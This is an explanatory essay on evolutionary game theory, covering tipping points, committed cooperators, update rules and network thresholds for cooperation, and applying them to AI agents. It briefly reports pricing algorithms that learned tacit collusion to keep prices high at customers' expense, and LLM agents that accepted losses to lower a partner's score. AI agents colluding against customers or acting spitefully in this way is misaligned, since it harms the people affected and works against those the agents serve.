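# Do cooperators on a network convert defectors, and does this hold for AI agents whose payoffs are set by their developers?

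## What it means for cooperators to convert defectors

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of populations whose members interact, earn payoffs and change their behaviour over time, with behaviour that earns higher payoffs tending to become more common. Biologists first used it to study animals. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) applies the same mathematics to people who learn by imitation, since a habit can spread by copying much as a gene spreads by reproduction. One of the field's central problems is why cooperation is common in nature and in human societies, even though helping others reduces the helper's own payoff and defectors, who never help, avoid that loss. Much of the research is about whether the network, meaning the pattern of who meets whom, can explain this, and when a few cooperators will spread through a population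 of defectors.

AI agents that act for people and companies now also deal with one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a catalogue of the risks this creates, lists evolutionary game theory as one way to study which dispositions competition will favor in these agents.

### Three games

The simplest model of cooperation is the donation game. A cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, which is larger than c. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player earns:

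| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Player defects | 3 | 0 |

A defector earns 1 more than a cooperator in both columns, because it avoids the cost. But two defectors earn nothing, while two cooperators earn 2 each. A game with this order of payoffs is called a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Suppose that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else (a "well-mixed" population) and that a share x of the players cooperate. A cooperator then earns 3x − 1 on average and a defector earns 3x. When 90% cooperate, cooperators earn 1.7 and defectors 2.7; when 10% cooperate, cooperators earn −0.7 and defectors 0.3. Defectors always earn 1 more, so players who copy whoever earns more will copy defectors, and the average payoff falls as they do. Szabó and Fáth's *Evolutionary games on graphs* shows that cooperation dies out in this setting under standard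 imitation rules, however many partners each player has.

In a stag hunt, cooperating is the best choice if enough others cooperate, and defecting is best otherwise. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but one who tries it alone goes hungry, while anyone can catch a hare alone. Nobody gains by defecting on a cooperator, so the obstacle to cooperation is doubt about what the others will do.

In the snowdrift game, also called hawk–dove, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each does best to shovel if the other won't, and to stay in the car if the other shovels. Cooperators and defectors can therefore coexist even in a well-mixed population, and letting players interact only with their neighbours tends to reduce cooperation in this game, according to EvoLudo's online tutorial *Cooperation in structured populations*.

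### A ring of ten players

In a network, each player plays only with its neighbours, the players it is linked to. A player's number of neighbours is its degree, k. For example, ten players sit around a table and each plays only with the players on its left and right, so k = 2. Nine defect and one cooperates. In the donation game above, the cooperator gives up 1 for each neighbour, gets nothing back and ends with −2. Its two neighbours earn 3 each, and the other seven earn 0.

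What happens next depends on the update rule, which determines how players change their behaviour. Under one common rule, which biologists call death-birth, a randomly chosen player copies the behaviour of one of its neighbours and is more likely to copy the one that earned more. Selection strength is how much payoffs affect this choice. At zero, the player is equally likely to copy either of its two neighbours, and at very high values it always copies the one that earned more.

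If the lone cooperator is drawn, both its neighbours are defectors, so it copies one and cooperation is gone. If a defector next to the cooperator is drawn, its neighbours are a cooperator with −2 and a defector with 0, so it will more often copy the defector. If it copies the cooperator instead, the two adjacent cooperators each receive 3 and lose 2, which leaves them with 1. The next defector along the ring then has a cooperator with 1 and a defector with 0 as neighbours. A cooperator in the middle of a longer block earns 4.

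Eventually all ten players behave the same way. A player's fixation probability is the chance that its behaviour is the one that spreads to everyone. If payoffs made no difference, this would be 10% for each player. *Evolutionary games on cycles with strong selection* (Altrock, Traulsen and Nowak, 2017) gives formulas for the exact probability of every step on a ring. At a selection strength of 0.1, one extra unit of payoff raises a neighbour's odds of being copied by about a tenth, and the lone cooperator's fixation probability under these formulas is 10.9%.

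Theorists would say that selection favours the cooperator on the ring, even though it fails to take over 89 times in 100. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) define the term in *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs*. Weak selection favours cooperation if n cooperators among N players take over with a probability above n/N. On large networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, k, this requires the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c to exceed k.

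Stronger selection does not always increase the advantage. At a selection strength of 1, the same formulas give a lone cooperator a 7.5% chance of taking over, which is lower than if payoffs made no difference, because its low initial payoff now counts for more. Three adjacent cooperators, however, would take over more than 77% of the time, compared with 30% by chance alone.

### Clusters on a grid

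In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May began this line of research with a paper whose main finding was that cooperators benefit from being next to each other. They placed cooperators and defectors on a square grid, where each player had eight neighbours, including diagonals. The players played a simplified Prisoner's Dilemma. A cooperator earned 1 from each cooperating neighbour, a defector earned a larger sum T from each cooperating neighbour, and nobody earned anything from a defector. After each round, all players simultaneously switched to the behaviour of whoever had the highest total earnings among their neighbours and themselves. Only the starting arrangement was random.

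Cooperators survived indefinitely over a wide range of T. The reason is easiest to see where a solid area of cooperators meets a solid area of defectors along a straight line, a case that Szabó and Fáth work through. A cooperator on the front line has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5, and one in the row behind earns 8. A defector on the front line touches three cooperators and earns 3T, while the defectors behind it earn nothing. So:

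- If T is below 5/3, the front-line defector sees a cooperator earning more than any defector in reach, and the cooperators advance.
- If T lies between 5/3 and 8/3, the front stands still. The defector has no reason to switch, and the front-line cooperator still sees the 8 behind it.
- Above 8/3 the defectors advance.

Cooperators in a block earn most of their payoff from one another, and defectors can exploit only those at the edge. Defectors also reduce their own earnings as they spread. A single defector in a field of cooperators earns 8T, more than any other player, so all eight neighbours copy it. The nine defectors then mostly face each other and earn less, and for T between 1 and 7/5 the eight converts go back to cooperating in the next round.

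Cooperators and defectors typically remained in a lasting mixture, and cooperators did not take over the population. In some cases the mixture froze, and in others patches of each kind kept invading the other. For most values of T, the final shares depended on the starting arrangement, and when cooperators were rare at the start, few of them happened to form the compact groups they needed. Some of the patterns arose because all players switched at the same moment. Szabó and Fáth report that when players update one at a time, the frozen patterns disappear and the population ends up all cooperating, all defecting, or in a mixture that no longer depends on the start.

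### Surviving, being favoured and tipping

These results support different claims, although it is easy to read them all as showing that "cooperators convert defectors". The differences matter to anyone who wants to act on the results.

Nowak and May showed that cooperators can survive among defectors on a grid. Some defectors become cooperators, but some cooperators also become defectors, so the population as a whole may never move towards cooperation.

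The ring result is about whether selection favours the cooperator, meaning that the cooperator is more likely to win than it would be if payoffs made no difference. A rise from 10% to 10.9% is enough. Researchers also call a behaviour "favoured" if, when players occasionally change behaviour at random, it is more common in the long run than chance would make it. Being favoured in either sense does not mean that cooperators will probably win.

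Tipping is the claim that once the share of cooperators passes a critical mass, the rest of the population changes too. The well-mixed donation game has no critical mass, because a defector's payoff is 1 higher than a cooperator's whatever the others do, but a stag hunt does. For example, if two cooperators get 4 each, a cooperator who meets a defector gets 0, and a defector always gets 2, then cooperators average 4x, where x is the share of the population that cooperates. This is more than 2 when over half the population cooperates. Above that point, copying whoever has the higher payoff leads everyone to cooperate, and below it, everyone ends up defecting. Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, found clear tipping in the stag hunt, but only under particular conditions in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the snowdrift game.

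A population can have a tipping point even if a lone cooperator would probably die out. In the stag hunt just described, the first cooperator earns 0 while everyone else earns 2, but a large enough group of cooperators would convert everyone else. Someone who adds a few cooperative agents to a population and expects the others to follow is relying on tipping. If cooperators can only survive, the others may keep defecting. If cooperation is only favoured, the added agents may raise the chance that the others follow by just a percentage point.

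### When the players are AI agents

An AI agent here means a program that takes actions over many steps towards a goal, usually with a large language model at its core. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts through its software tools, observes the result and starts again.

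Each agent has a developer, meaning whoever trains or instructs it. Developers choose what to reward in training and write the agent's instructions. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), an experiment with agents on a network, the stated goal was to "maximize your own ECUs", a unit of money in the game. Those who deploy an agent also decide what it may do, whom it will meet and how many copies will run. The classical models have no counterpart to this control over the number of copies. Reid and colleagues note that many agents can run from a single specification, with the same flaw in each. All ten players on the ring could run the same program, and one edit to their shared instructions could turn them all into cooperators or defectors without any player copying a neighbour.

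The results above rest on four assumptions, each of which is open to doubt for such agents.

The first assumption is that everyone plays a known game with fixed payoffs, but real deployments do not come with a payoff table. Two purchasing agents that share information could be in a donation game or a stag hunt, depending on what the information is worth and to whom. Which game they are in may determine whether tipping is possible at all.

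The theory also assumes that players change their behaviour by copying successful neighbours. *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, which reports a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment on a grid, stresses that the network results depend crucially on this assumption. It is uncertain whether people behave this way, and more doubtful that AI agents do. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) points out that evolutionary dynamics describe selection among rules, whereas the language-model agents it examines are fixed. An agent may still act differently after reading what its neighbours did, but that need not mean it is copying the best-paid one. Imitation could still occur among the agents' users. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models users who choose and instruct their assistants by imitating other users whose assistants perform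 better.

In the classical models, a player's payoff measures both what it gets and how readily its behaviour spreads. With AI agents these can be separate, because the material payoff goes to the people an agent acts for, while what the agent pursues comes from its training and instructions. An agent may also give weight to others' payoffs as well as its own, as *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) assumes in its model. A developer can build an agent that always cooperates, even at a loss, or one that always defects, however well its cooperating neighbours do. Neither would respond to the payoffs that drive change on the ring and the grid.

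The fourth assumption concerns what players can know about one another. A player who copies a neighbour with a higher payoff must see what its neighbours do and what payoffs they get. How much it must see depends on the update rule. *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* notes that death-birth updating requires information about all neighbours, while pairwise comparison, another standard rule, requires information about only one. The cooperators on the ring and the grid don't need this information to cooperate, because they help everyone. A conditional cooperator helps only those it believes are cooperators, so it must first distinguish them from defectors. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent on the open internet may meet counterparties whose identity or reliability it cannot verify. A defector can also describe itself as cooperative without lowering its own payoff.

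## Deciding which game the agents are playing

The first of the theory's assumptions to check is which game the agents are playing, because the game largely determines whether there is a tipping point to estimate.

### Finding the tipping point

A game between two players with two choices has four payoffs, and game theorists use the same four letters for them. R is what each player gets when both cooperate, and P is what each gets when both defect. When one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. Which game it is depends on whether T is larger than R and whether S is larger than P. If players in a well-mixed population copy whoever earns more, the outcomes are:

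| | P > S: against a defector, defecting pays more | S > P: against a defector, cooperating pays more |
|---|---|---|
| R > T: against a cooperator, cooperating pays more | Stag hunt: all cooperate or all defect, depending on the start | Harmony game: all cooperate |
| T > R: against a cooperator, defecting pays more | Prisoner's Dilemma: all defect | Snowdrift game: a lasting mixture |

Suppose again that a share x of the population cooperates. A cooperator earns xR + (1 − x)S on average and a defector earns xT + (1 − x)P. The two are equal when x(R − T) = (1 − x)(P − S), which gives

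x* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

In a stag hunt, R − T and P − S are both positive, so x* lies between 0 and 1. Above x*, cooperators earn more than defectors and their share grows, and below x* it shrinks. A population at exactly x* could stay there, but the point is unstable because a small change in either direction would grow. In the snowdrift game, the same formula gives the stable mixture that the population moves towards. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, it gives no share between 0 and 1.

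For example, purchasing agents can share supplier quotes with each other or keep them private. If both agents in a pair share, each saves its client 5. If neither shares, each saves 1. If only one shares, it saves 0 and the other saves 3. The tipping point is 1 / (2 + 1), or one third. When 40% of agents share, a sharer saves 2.0 on average and a non-sharer 1.8. When 30% share, a sharer saves 1.5 and a non-sharer 1.6.

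This result depends heavily on T, an agent's payoff for keeping its quotes private when its partner shares. Raising T from 3 to 4.5 doubles the tipping point to two thirds. If T is above 5, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma and has no tipping point.

### Adding players that always cooperate

The formula for x* applies when every agent in the population can change its strategy. Someone who adds cooperative agents may instead add committed cooperators, called "zealots" in the physics literature, which cooperate whatever they earn. They can tip a population into cooperation even when their share of it is well below x*.

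Cardillo and Masuda studied what committed cooperators do in three games. They fixed R at 1 and P at 0 and varied T and S. In their basic model, everyone plays everyone. One randomly chosen player then compares its average payoff with that of another and copies the other's behaviour with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is how much more the other player earned and β is the selection strength. Physicists call this the Fermi rule. With β = 10, a player copies someone who earned 0.5 more 99.3% of the time, and someone who earned 0.5 less 0.7% of the time. With β = 1, these figures are 62% and 38%.

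Committed cooperators play like everyone else, and others can copy them, but they never change strategy. All the other players start as defectors, according to Cardillo's (2020) slides on the same work, *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games on networks triggered by zealots*. The main simulations had 10,000 players, a selection strength of 10 and 50 runs per setting, with committed cooperators ranging from none to half of the population.

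| Game | T | S | Behaviour of the other players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.5 | −0.5 | Almost all defected until committed cooperators made up about 15% of the population; above that, all cooperated |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.5 | −0.5 | Almost all defected throughout |
| Snowdrift | 1.5 | 0.5 | Fewer cooperated as the number of committed cooperators rose |

In this stag hunt x* is 50%, yet 15% committed cooperators was enough. Players occasionally copy someone who earns less, so some defectors copy the committed cooperators even while defecting pays more. Many switch back, but until then they add to the number of cooperators. With enough committed cooperators, the total share of cooperators passes 50% and cooperating becomes the better choice for everyone. Cardillo and Masuda found this jump in cooperation at all the stag-hunt payoffs they tried.

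The Prisoner's Dilemma in the table is a donation game with b = 1.5 and c = 0.5, the same ratio as in the earlier examples. Defectors always earn 0.5 more than cooperators, and adding committed cooperators doesn't change that. Under Cardillo and Masuda's equations, only about 0.3% of the other players cooperate at any time, even with 40 committed cooperators for every 100 of them. Results for other Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs were mixed.

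In the snowdrift game, committed cooperators do work that others would have done. Without them, half the population cooperates. If they make up 20% of the population and players reliably copy whoever earns more, only about three eighths of the others cooperate, so the total is still about half. Adding cooperative agents to such a population would mostly give the existing agents a reason to stop cooperating.

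The 15% figure for the stag hunt needs care because Cardillo and Masuda's equations for an infinite population, with the same payoffs and selection strength, put the threshold at about 0.4. Part of the gap arises because the simulations measure committed cooperators as a share of everyone, while the equations measure them relative to the other players. A threshold of 0.4 therefore means 40 for every 100 others, or 29% of everyone. The remaining gap between 15% and 29% may arise because players in the simulations met about ten random partners per round instead of everyone, so a cooperator would sometimes earn more than a defector by luck and win extra converts.

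### How much the copying rule and the network matter

According to the equations, lowering the selection strength β from 10 to 1 reduces the stag-hunt threshold from about 40 committed cooperators for every 100 other players to about 8, or 7% of everyone. At β = 100, the population did not tip even with 50 committed cooperators for every 100 others. When β is that high, players almost never copy someone who earns less, so the committed cooperators win few converts and must bring the population close to x* by themselves.

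In the Prisoner's Dilemma, weaker selection produces more cooperation. Cooperation rises steadily as committed cooperators are added, with no tipping point, because payoffs have little influence on whom players copy. At β = 1, the equations imply that 10 committed cooperators for every 100 others lead about 15% of the others to cooperate, and 20 lead about 31%. In the snowdrift game, weak selection reverses the earlier result, so committed cooperators raise cooperation among the others.

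Cardillo and Masuda also tried replicator dynamics, in which players copy others in proportion to their payoff plus a constant. With this rule, they report a tipping point in all three games at about 30 committed cooperators for every 100 others, whether selection is weak or strong. But the constant keeps selection mild. Even at their strongest setting, players copy a lone defector among cooperators only about 25% more often than they copy a cooperator. By contrast, under the Fermi rule with β = 10, a cooperator is about 150 times as likely to copy a defector who earns 0.5 more as that defector is to copy the cooperator. The figure of 30 is doubtful, because a table in the same paper lists 50 for the Prisoner's Dilemma, 6 for the stag hunt and no value for the snowdrift game.

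The structure of the network can also matter. Cardillo and Masuda placed 1,000 players on networks with an average of six neighbours each and added up each player's payoffs from its neighbours, with β = 10. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, committed cooperators had a large effect only on networks with hubs, which are a few players with very many neighbours. On those networks, cooperation among the other players jumped once committed cooperators made up more than about 25% of the population. A hub that cooperates with many cooperating neighbours has a much higher total than any of them, so they copy it. Most of this effect disappeared when Cardillo and Masuda divided each player's total by its number of neighbours.

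The paper behind that result gives T = 1.5 and S = 0.5 for the Prisoner's Dilemma on networks, but by its own definitions those values make a snowdrift game. Cardillo's slides show the same result with S = −0.5, so S = 0.5 is almost certainly a misprint.

Hubs can create a tipping point even without committed cooperators. *How mutation alters the evolutionary dynamics of cooperation on networks* (Ichinose, Satotani and Sayama, 2017) reports simulations of a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.25 and S = −0.25 on networks with hubs, again with summed payoffs, an average of four neighbours and a selection strength of 0.1. The calculated tipping point was 40% cooperators, but this was only approximate. Of 500 runs that started with 20% cooperators, 93 ended with everyone cooperating and 407 with everyone defecting.

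Their tipping point also disappeared when players had a 1% chance of switching at random after each update, and cooperators and defectors coexisted instead. Language models usually generate their outputs with some randomness, so a prediction of tipping that holds only for error-free players is a weak basis for a decision about AI agents.

The share of the population that must be committed cooperators to tip a stag hunt therefore ranges from under 10% to more than a third in a single model, depending on how players copy each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, tipping requires a mild copying rule or a network with hubs. When no players are committed, the threshold set by the network's structure has to be calculated separately.

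### When the same agents meet again

Repetition can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose two players play the donation game, and after each round they play another with probability w. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w), which is ten when w = 0.9.

Now compare two rules for playing the whole series. A defector always defects. A reciprocator, which is a kind of conditional cooperator, starts by cooperating and stops if its partner defects. Two reciprocators earn (b − c)/(1 − w) each. A reciprocator that meets a defector loses c in the opening round and nothing afterwards, while the defector gains b once. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, the expected totals are:

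| | Partner is a reciprocator | Partner is a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 20 | −1 |
| Defector | 3 | 0 |

Defecting still pays more within any single round. Over the whole series, however, a player who expects to meet a reciprocator does better to be one, and these totals have the order of a stag hunt. This is true whenever (b − c)/(1 − w) is larger than b, which simplifies to w > c/b. Putting the totals into the formula for x* gives the share above which reciprocators earn more than defectors:

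x* = c(1 − w) / (w(b − c)).

With the numbers above, the threshold is 0.1/1.8, or 5.6%. If w is 0.5, so that partners meet twice on average, the threshold is 50%. If w is one third or less, there is no threshold. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* gives the totals for any four payoffs. Two reciprocators each get R/(1 − w), and two defectors each get P/(1 − w). When a reciprocator meets a defector, the reciprocator gets S + wP/(1 − w) and the defector gets T + wP/(1 − w).

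The 5.6% threshold applies only to reciprocators. Unconditional cooperators raise it, because a defector earns 3 from them in every round, or 30 over the series, while a reciprocator earns 20. If 10% of the population cooperates unconditionally, the share of reciprocators needed rises from 5.6% to 10.6%. In a one-off stag hunt, unconditional cooperators would have helped to move the population toward cooperation.

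For AI agents, w is also easy to overestimate. It should measure the chance that the same two parties meet again and each knows how the other behaved. Two agents could trade a thousand times a day and still have an effective w near zero if they keep no record between sessions, or if a defector can return under a new name.

People outside the game may not want the agents to cooperate. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a simulated market in which simple pricing algorithms learned, without communicating, to charge more than competitive prices. For sellers, keeping prices high is cooperation and undercutting a rival is defection, so customers are better off when sellers defect.

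### Experiments on naming conventions

The best-known experiments on tipping are about conventions. For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants were paired at random within their group, and both partners saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it at the same time. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each person saw only their own and their partner's choice.

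Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name, and varied their share of the group. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% or more, between 72% and 100% of the other members were using it. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and in one pair of groups a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

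Both names pay the same, so the formula puts x* at one half. A quarter was enough because people went by their own recent experience. Centola and colleagues could predict 80% of choices with a model in which each person uses their last twelve or so encounters to pick the name likely to pay best. If a quarter of the group uses the new name, about one person in 70 will have met it in more than half of those encounters by chance. That person switches, which makes the new name slightly more common for everyone else. People with shorter memories are easier to tip in this model, and Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal figure.

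In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a similar game with language-model agents. Every agent in a population used the same model. In each interaction, two agents each picked a name, and both gained 100 points if the names matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt included an instruction to maximise its own points and a list of its last few interactions, but did not mention a wider population. When the agents started with no history and ten possible names, all populations reached a shared convention.

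To test for tipping, the researchers allowed only two names, Q and M, and gave every agent a memory of everyone using the same name. They then made some agents use the other name permanently and looked for the smallest number of these agents that made the rest switch. The models date from 2023 and 2024.

| Model | Agents | Committed agents needed to replace M with Q | Committed agents needed to replace Q with M |
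|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The payoffs were identical in all eight cases, so x* was always one half, but the number of committed agents needed ranged from none to two thirds of the population. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any committed agents. An agent with an empty memory showed no significant preference for either name. The preference for M appeared only once agents had a history, so testing them one at a time would not have revealed it. Each result comes from ten runs, or three for Llama 3, so the exact numbers are rough, but the spread is wide. For language-model agents, a payoff table can show whether a tipping point is likely to exist, but locating it reliably requires tests on the actual population.

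Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may have read about the naming game in training, which could produce the same behaviour. Ashery and colleagues had found that conventions and collective preferences also form with random strings as names and with reworded instructions, although those checks did not cover tipping. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends the naming game as a standard setting for comparing such populations with people and theory, and argues that the objection overlooks the collective preferences. The spread in the table also counts against simple recall, because models reproducing the published result with people should have tipped near 25%, and only Claude was consistently close.

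Neither experiment shows that cooperators convert defectors when defecting has the higher payoff. The naming game and the donation game differ most clearly in what the last holdouts gain by switching. If 90% of a population in Ashery and colleagues' naming game has adopted the new name, someone who keeps the old name averages −35 points per interaction, and someone who switches averages 85. A defector in the donation game would lose 1 by switching to cooperation, however large the cooperating majority. Cardillo and Masuda suggest testing their results on people in an experiment like Centola and colleagues', but with the payoffs from Cardillo and Masuda's games.

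A committed minority can also tip a population towards a worse outcome. In a stag hunt, enough committed defectors can end cooperation by the same process that lets committed cooperators start it.

### A procedure for classifying a deployment

For a given population of agents, the game can be worked out in five steps.

1. Write down what cooperating and defecting mean as actions that appear in the agents' logs, such as sending a supplier quote or withholding it. If the agents are only settling on a shared format or standard term, and nobody gains by being the odd one out, they are in a coordination game and the naming experiments are a reasonable guide.
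2. Estimate R, S, T and P as material payoffs to the people behind the agents, including fees and computing costs. Logs may contain few cases in which one agent cooperated and the other defected. If so, run test pairs with one agent instructed to cooperate and the other to defect.
3. Compare T with R and S with P, and read the game off the table at the start of this section.
4. Estimate w from how often the same two parties meet again and can recognise each other. If agents could respond to a partner's past behaviour, recalculate the four payoffs for the whole series and compare them again.
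5. If the result is a stag hunt, calculate x* for the highest and lowest plausible value of each payoff. If T could be larger than R within that range, don't rely on tipping.

Suppose tests on the purchasing agents show that an agent that withholds its quotes from a sharer saves 6, not 3. With R = 5, S = 0 and P = 1, a single meeting is then a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the agents recognise each other, sharers stop sharing when a partner withholds, and w is 0.5, the totals become R = 10, S = 1, T = 7 and P = 2, which make the game a stag hunt with a tipping point at 25%.

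This procedure classifies the game by what the agents' clients gain, but the agents may be pursuing something else and so playing a different game from the one in the payoff table. Ashery and colleagues noticed that their agents often treated the other player as an opponent and sometimes accepted a loss to lower its score, even though the two players always received equal payoffs.

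## Calculating the threshold the network sets

If the agents are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a network can help cooperators, because players who copy their neighbours end up next to players like themselves. The minimum ratio of b to c at which this clustering outweighs the cost of cooperating depends on the number of neighbours, the population size and the update rule.

### Why b/c must exceed k

The b/c > k rule for the donation game comes from *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006). It holds when selection is weak and the number of players, N, is much larger than k. The paper uses death-birth updating, as on the ring of ten players. A random player gives up its behaviour and adopts a neighbour's, with a slightly higher chance of adopting the behaviour of a neighbour that earned more.

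The reason is easiest to see when a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty place between them. Each has k − 1 other neighbours. Since behaviour spreads only between neighbours, cooperators tend to be near other cooperators. If k = 4 and 10% of a large population cooperates, the paper's equations give the cooperator an average of 1.2 cooperators among its three other neighbours, and the defector 0.2. This difference of one is the same for any share of cooperators and any k.

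The cooperator gains b from its one extra cooperating neighbour but gives up c for each of its k neighbours, while the defector gives up nothing. The cooperator is therefore ahead by b − ck, which is positive when b/c > k. With k = 4 and c = 1, it is behind by 1 if b = 3 and ahead by 1 if b = 5. Each additional neighbour reduces the cooperator's lead by c, so cooperation does best when players have few neighbours. Experimenters have since tested this prediction on people.

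The calculation is approximate because it treats the network as having no closed loops. *Games on graphs* (Allen and Nowak, 2014) reviews exact proofs that give the same rule for large populations. In simulations with 100 and 500 players, Ohtsuki and colleagues found that b/c had to exceed k, but exceeding it slightly was not always enough. The rule matched the simulations less closely with 100 players than with 500.

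### The update rule can remove the threshold

Small changes in how players copy each other lead to very different thresholds:

| Update rule | What happens at each step | Threshold for b/c on a large network |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | A random player copies one of its neighbours, more often one with a high payoff | k |
| Imitation | A random player keeps its own behaviour or copies a neighbour, with chances that depend on payoff | k + 2 |
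| Pairwise comparison | A random player compares its payoff with that of one random neighbour, and may copy it | None: cooperation is never favoured |
| Birth-death | A player, more often one with a high payoff, passes its behaviour to a random neighbour | None: cooperation is never favoured |

Under imitation updating, a player with a higher payoff is less likely to switch strategy. Defectors next to cooperators earn high payoffs, so they are harder to convert than under death-birth updating. On a large ring, the b/c threshold is 2 under death-birth updating and 4 under imitation, so a b/c of 3 exceeds the threshold only under death-birth updating.

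Under birth-death updating, a cooperator competes directly with the defector next to it. The cooperator still has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does, but the defector also gets help from the cooperator it is competing with, so both receive help from the same number of players. Only the cooperator gives up some of its payoff to help, so the defector always has the higher payoff.

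Allen and Nowak attribute the difference to whose payoffs a cooperator has to beat. Under death-birth updating, the cooperator competes with players two steps away, the other neighbours of the empty place, who receive less help from its cluster than it does. Under birth-death updating and pairwise comparison, it competes with its immediate neighbours, whom it helps directly. Imitation involves both kinds of competition.

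The Fermi rule, which Cardillo and Masuda used in their simulations, is a form of pairwise comparison. With weak selection and no committed cooperators, a network of players who follow this rule will not favour cooperation in the donation game at any b/c. Applying the b/c > k rule to AI agents therefore requires evidence that the agents, or the people who configure them, compare several neighbours with each other and give little weight to their own payoffs.

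### Small and densely connected populations

The b/c > k rule is too optimistic for small populations. For death-birth updating and weak selection, the exact threshold is

(b/c)* = (N − 2) / (N/k − 2).

*Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph* (Taylor, Day and Wild, 2007) derives the threshold for networks that look the same from every pair of positions. *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011) extends the result to every network on which all players have the same number of neighbours.

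With 100 players and k = 4, the threshold is 98/23, or 4.26, which is close to k. With 20 players it is 18/3, or 6. With eight players the denominator is zero, and no benefit is large enough. For the ring of ten the threshold is 2.67, just below the b/c of 3 in that example. Allen and Nowak give a separate finite-population formula for imitation, under which the same ring would need a b/c above 8.5.

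The threshold rises steeply as players in a small population gain more neighbours. For 20 players it is:

| Neighbours per player (k) | Threshold for b/c |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 13.5 |
| 8 | 36 |
| 9 | 81 |
| 10 or more | None |

In general, there is no threshold when N is at most 2k, because the players two steps from a cooperator are largely the same players it helps directly, so its help goes to its own competitors. A team of six agents that all work with one another has N = 6 and k = 5, so N is well below 2k. A team of 12 in which each agent works with seven others also has no threshold, since 2k is 14. Making cooperation more valuable would not favor cooperators in either team, but removing links could.

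This limit applies to a lone cooperator and to cooperators in random positions. Chen and colleagues give a formula for any starting arrangement, under which a well-placed group can be favoured even when a lone cooperator is not. Suppose eight agents form two teams of four, and each agent deals with its three teammates and one member of the other team. Then k = 4 and N = 2k, so a lone cooperator is never favoured. But if all four members of one team cooperate from the start, the threshold is 10.

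Adding cooperators can raise the threshold if they are poorly placed. In a network of 12 players with three neighbours each, the threshold for one cooperator is 5. A second cooperator next to the first lowers it to between 4.4 and 4.7, depending on whether the two share a neighbour. Three cooperators placed more than two steps apart raise it to 6. Chen and colleagues also show a network where a lone cooperator has a threshold of 28 but one larger group has no threshold. On large networks, the threshold is close to k for every arrangement.

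### How much being favoured is worth

In a population of 100, a b/c above the threshold means only that a lone cooperator's chance of taking over is higher than 1%.

Another of Chen and colleagues' formulas gives an estimate of the gain. For 100 players with four neighbours each, b = 5, c = 1 and a selection strength of 0.01, b/c is above the threshold of 4.26. A lone cooperator's chance of taking over rises from 1% to about 1.3%, so it still dies out almost 99 times in 100. Ten cooperators in random positions take over about 13% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The larger group's better chance therefore comes mostly from its size.

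Above the threshold, a lone defector among cooperators also has less than a 1/N chance of taking over. So if players occasionally switch at random, the population will cooperate more than half the time over a very long period. But Allen and Nowak report that frequent random switching raises the threshold in every type of network they examined, because it breaks up the clusters. A deployment of a few months may also be far too short for this long-run average to matter.

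The formulas in this area also assume weak selection. On the ring of ten, increasing the selection strength from 0.1 to 1 turned the lone cooperator's small advantage into a disadvantage. If users quickly drop any assistant that earns less than its rivals, selection among assistants is strong, and the formulas may give the wrong answer.

### Networks with hubs

Players in real networks rarely all have the same number of neighbours. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) gives a way to calculate the death-birth threshold for any network under weak selection. The method uses random walkers, which move from player to player along the links, to trace each player's behaviour back through the players it was copied from. The trails from any two players eventually meet at a common source, and the longer this takes, the less likely the two players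 are to behave alike.

The calculation has three steps:

1. For each pair of players, find the expected time until two walkers that start from them meet. These times are the solution of a set of linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly.
2. Average the meeting times over players at the two ends of a random walk of one, two and three steps. Call the averages t₁, t₂ and t₃.
3. The threshold is t₂ / (t₃ − t₁). If t₃ is not larger than t₁, cooperation is never favoured.

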